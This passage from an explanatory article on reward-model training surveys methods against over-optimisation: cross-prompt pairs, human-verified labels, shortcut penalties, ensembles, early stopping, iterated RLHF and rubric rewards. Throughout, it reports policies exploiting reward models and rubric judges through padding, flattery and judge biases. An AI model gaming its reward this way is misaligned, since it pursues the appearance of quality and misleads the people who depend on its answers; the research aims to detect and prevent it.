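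| RewardBench, hard chat questions | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| Best-of-64 win rate, adjusted for length | 40.5% | 62.8% |
| Average length of best-of-64 answers, in characters | 2,992 | 1,770 |

Using the new model's labels for DPO training also raised the policy's length-adjusted win rate from 33.5% to 52.5%. The neutral pairs contributed little. Without them, the win rate was 51.7% and the score on another chat test was slightly higher. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also found the cross-prompt pairs effective, and proposes going further by searching for responses that fool the reward model and adding them to its training data.

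The cross-prompt method targets only features that don't depend on the prompt. This excludes sycophancy, because whether an answer flatters the user depends on what the user said. None of the added pairs compares two answers to the same question, so a flexible reward model could fit them all by learning to check the topic first and then prefer the longer of two relevant answers. The experiment produced shorter answers, which suggests this didn't fully happen. The lower reasoning score may be a related side effect, since learning to recognise off-topic answers gives a model no practice at finding errors in a proof.

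Correcting wrong labels requires checking them. Movva and colleagues addressed one known problem by swapping the chosen and rejected labels on pairs that penalised refusals. Liu, Zeng and colleagues attempted to check labels on a much larger scale, starting with 40 million public preference pairs and keeping 26 million.

In the first stage, annotators verify a small set of pairs, using search engines to check facts and running code where necessary. A reward model is then scored against their labels, and the system retrieves more similar pairs when the model gives the correct label a lower probability. If that probability, p, is above 0.5, the system retrieves 8(1 − p) pairs, rounded up, which means one pair at 0.9 and four at 0.6. If the model is wrong, it retrieves eight. Language models label the new pairs after seeing similar examples that people have verified. The second stage applies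 this process to millions more pairs without human help, and filters them using a reward model trained only on human-verified labels.

One round of the first stage shows how much the human checking mattered. The scores are averages over reward-model benchmarks.

| What annotators could use | Score |
|---|---|
| No new annotation | 71.0 |
| Only the conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
| Also notes by a language model on what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
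| Also search engines, code execution and other models | 74.2 |

The smallest gain may not be real, because the same annotators labelled a different set of pairs under each condition, and the sets themselves differed by up to 0.6 points. The largest gain came when annotators could look things up, which fits the earlier evidence that people approve of errors they can't check. Filtering by language models without human examples added only 0.1 points. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on the initial model.

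This method's score of 86.5% on the hard version of RM-Bench is the strongest evidence that careful labels help a reward model resist misleading style. But the method can't correct mistakes that a search engine and a second opinion don't catch, such as poor personal advice. The automatic filter also tends to keep pairs that agree with the human-trained reward model, so any consistent error in that model will affect millions of labels.

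### Training the reward model to ignore shortcuts

Developers can also keep an existing dataset and change how the reward model learns from it, to help stop the model from learning the wrong rule from correct labels.

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, measure a list of possible shortcuts in every response. A program counts length and variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o rates qualities such as sycophancy. The training loss then gets two extra terms:

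loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − λ₁K) + λ₂ × (sum of squared correlations)

K is close to 1 if the two responses have similar shortcut features and close to 0 if those features differ a lot. Subtracting K forces the model to separate responses with similar shortcut features by a wider margin, which it can only do by finding some other difference between them. The last term penalises any correlation between the reward and each shortcut across a batch of responses.

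The first change is small at the settings used, where λ₁ never exceeds 0.1. When a pair's scores are equal, it raises the size of the gradient from 0.50 to at most 0.52. Most of the effect therefore probably comes from the penalty on correlations.

With this method, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 87.8 on RewardBench, compared with 84.7 for a model trained in the ordinary way on the same data. On RM-Bench, the new model's scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy, yet its accuracy on the hard version was 46.9%, still below chance. A near-zero correlation over a whole benchmark evidently doesn't mean the model ignores style in each comparison. Similarly, bullet points can predict the label in opposite directions in maths and chat, so that the two effects cancel overall.

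The penalty also assumes that developers have listed the right shortcuts and that the reward should be unrelated to all of them, but length is sometimes relevant to quality. Ye and colleagues even listed helpfulness, as rated by GPT-4o, although a reward model should track helpfulness.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, test for shortcuts during training instead. For each pair, simple rules produce versions of the chosen response with plainer formatting, less padding or fewer stock phrases. The current reward model scores these versions, and the pair gets a weight of

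weight = max(0.1, 1 − s)

where s is the average change in the reward gap, plus a penalty if the rejected response now wins. Suppose the chosen response leads by 1.2, and its plain version leads by 0.9. The gap has changed by 0.3, so the pair keeps 70% of its influence on training. If the plain version instead falls 0.2 behind, the gap has changed by 1.4 and the pair keeps only 10%.

On the hard version of RM-Bench, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for an 8-billion-parameter one. The overall RewardBench 2 score rose by 2.6 points for the smaller model and 0.1 for the larger. Computing the weights only once, before training, lowered the smaller model's RM-Bench average from 69.0 to 66.4, because an untrained reward model hasn't yet learned the shortcuts it later relies on.

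Giving misleading pairs less weight reduces their influence but doesn't teach the model the correct preference, which may be why the smaller model only reached chance accuracy on the hard version. The method also reduces the weight of pairs in which formatting does improve the answer. It checks only the chosen response, although a shortcut can also be a feature that rejected responses share.

*HARVE* edits a reward model after training. The model's last layer computes the score as w·h, where h is the model's internal representation of the response and w is a fixed list of weights. From a small set of good and exploitative responses, the method estimates which directions in h correspond to known tricks, then removes the part of w that points along them, so the score no longer responds to those directions. The paper reports better resistance to exploitation across eight reward models without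 a loss of general ability. But if a trick shares a direction with a good quality, the edit will also make the score less sensitive to that quality.

Changes to the training method have had mixed results. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared several modified versions of a 27-billion-parameter reward model and found that the original, trained with the ordinary loss, was the best on average. They limit this conclusion to that one family of models.

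### Pessimistic scores and early stopping

Developers can make over-optimisation harder by training an ensemble of reward models on the same data, with different random starting points, and combining their scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) was an early study of this method. Developers can average the scores or use the lowest as a pessimistic estimate. The following scores are invented.

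| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Strange answer | 6.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| Padded answer | 2.9 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 |

Only one of the three models scores the strange answer too high, so ranking answers by their lowest score rules it out, but ranking them by their average doesn't. All three models score the padded answer too high, and it wins under both rules.

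*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles did better than single reward models. Ensembles whose members differed from the start of pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from raw text, worked better than those whose members differed only in the later fine-tuning. But even the more varied ensembles didn't eliminate reward hacking, because all the members made similar errors.

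A simple formula shows why adding members has a limit. If each of k models has errors with variance v, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, the average score has an error variance of

v × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

If each reward model's error has variance v, averaging five models with independent errors reduces the variance to 0.2v. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 0.6v, and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.5v. Models trained on the same biased labels will have highly correlated errors, so an ensemble doesn't correct for annotators who reward the wrong thing. Pessimistic scoring can also penalise an unusually good answer if one model scores it too low.

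Early stopping limits over-optimisation much as a smaller KL budget does. Razin and colleagues note that this is why developers commonly run reinforcement learning for only a few passes over the data. In their experiments, the best reward model depended on when training stopped, because high variance helped at first and inaccuracy caused harm later.

Since the proxy score can't show when to stop training, developers need a second measure that doesn't affect training. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the judge used in training and a stronger judge from a different model family grade the same responses to unfamiliar prompts every 20 training steps. If the training judge's score keeps rising while the stronger judge's score falls, the policy is probably exploiting the training judge. The stronger judge can also be wrong, and if both judges reward flattery, their scores will rise together.

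### New comparisons in each round

Developers can stop training early to avoid responses unfamiliar to the reward model, or collect new comparisons so that it learns about them. In iterated RLHF, the current policy generates new pairs of responses, annotators label them, and developers retrain the reward model before training the policy again. This addresses both over-optimisation and wrong rules that the original pairs never contradicted. Christiano and colleagues' Pong agent needed new comparisons collected during training to learn to score points.

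Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on a policy with 410 million parameters. A much larger reward model supplied the gold reward and labelled responses to 1,000 prompts in each round. Over-optimisation generally decreased from one round to the next, but most methods gained little after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth with every method tested.

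Keeping all the earlier comparisons and adding the new ones worked far better than using only the latest or taking a fixed-size sample. This fits the method's purpose, since a reward model trained without the earlier comparisons may reward the first round's mistakes again. However, the training set grows with every round.

Developers also have to choose which model to start each round of training from. Restarting from the original supervised model was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve. Continuing from the latest policy, or from a blend of earlier ones, often failed to undo damage from an early round. A policy that has learned to give nearly the same answer every time produces pairs with few differences to label.

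The slowing gains roughly match Gao and colleagues' untested estimate that the benefit of k rounds grows with log k. That formula gives gains of 0.69 units for the second round, 0.41 for the third and 0.29 for the fourth. The comparison is loose because the estimate assumes that each round continues training the policy from where the previous round stopped.

Wolf and colleagues used very small models and labelled all new pairs with the same gold reward they used for evaluation. Human annotators may be less able to judge the policy's later responses than its early ones. If they reward confident mistakes, each new round will add more labels favouring such mistakes. Iteration therefore helps when the reward model mispredicts the annotators' preferences, but it does not correct the annotators' own errors.

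### Replacing the overall choice with a rubric

A rubric divides an overall judgement into separate criteria, which makes it harder for a general impression to determine the label. This mainly addresses labels that reward the wrong thing. An LLM judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share that the response meets:

reward = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and sₖ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a user asks whether they can take ibuprofen with a blood thinner. The rubric gives 5 points for warning about bleeding, 3 for recommending a pharmacist or doctor and 2 for explaining the reason for the warning. An answer that gives the warning and the reason but doesn't recommend a pharmacist or doctor gets 7/10 = 0.7. The rubric gives no points directly for length or charm, and its designers can see what they are rewarding.

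Policies can exploit rubrics too. The judge may credit a response for a criterion it doesn't meet, for instance when the response mentions bleeding but doesn't warn against the combination. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately gave a judge biases, and the policy learned to exploit them. Because the researchers knew the biases, they could identify when the exploitation began and study what makes a bias easy to find and useful for gaining reward.

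A better judge reduces this problem but can't correct a rubric that leaves something out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model on medical questions with a strong judge, then had three frontier models compare its answers with the original model's. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they compared the answers without it. The verdict must therefore have reversed on at least 64% of prompts.

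The judges without a rubric may have the same stylistic biases as other LLM judges, so they aren't a perfect standard. Even so, a reversal this large makes it hard to treat a rising rubric score as evidence of better answers. In the ibuprofen example, a policy could add a dozen irrelevant warnings without losing a point, because no criterion rewards clarity or brevity.

*Rubric Dropout* tries to limit exploitation by randomly leaving out some criteria at each training step, so the policy can't adapt to one fixed list. This can't help with a quality that was never on the list. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead looks for defects in the rubric and repairs them before training. Both methods are recent, and a repair made in advance may miss a weakness that appears only once a policy has learned to exploit it. Developers can look for such weaknesses during training by asking people or other models to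 compare whole answers without the rubric, although those comparisons have the same biases that the rubric was meant to avoid.
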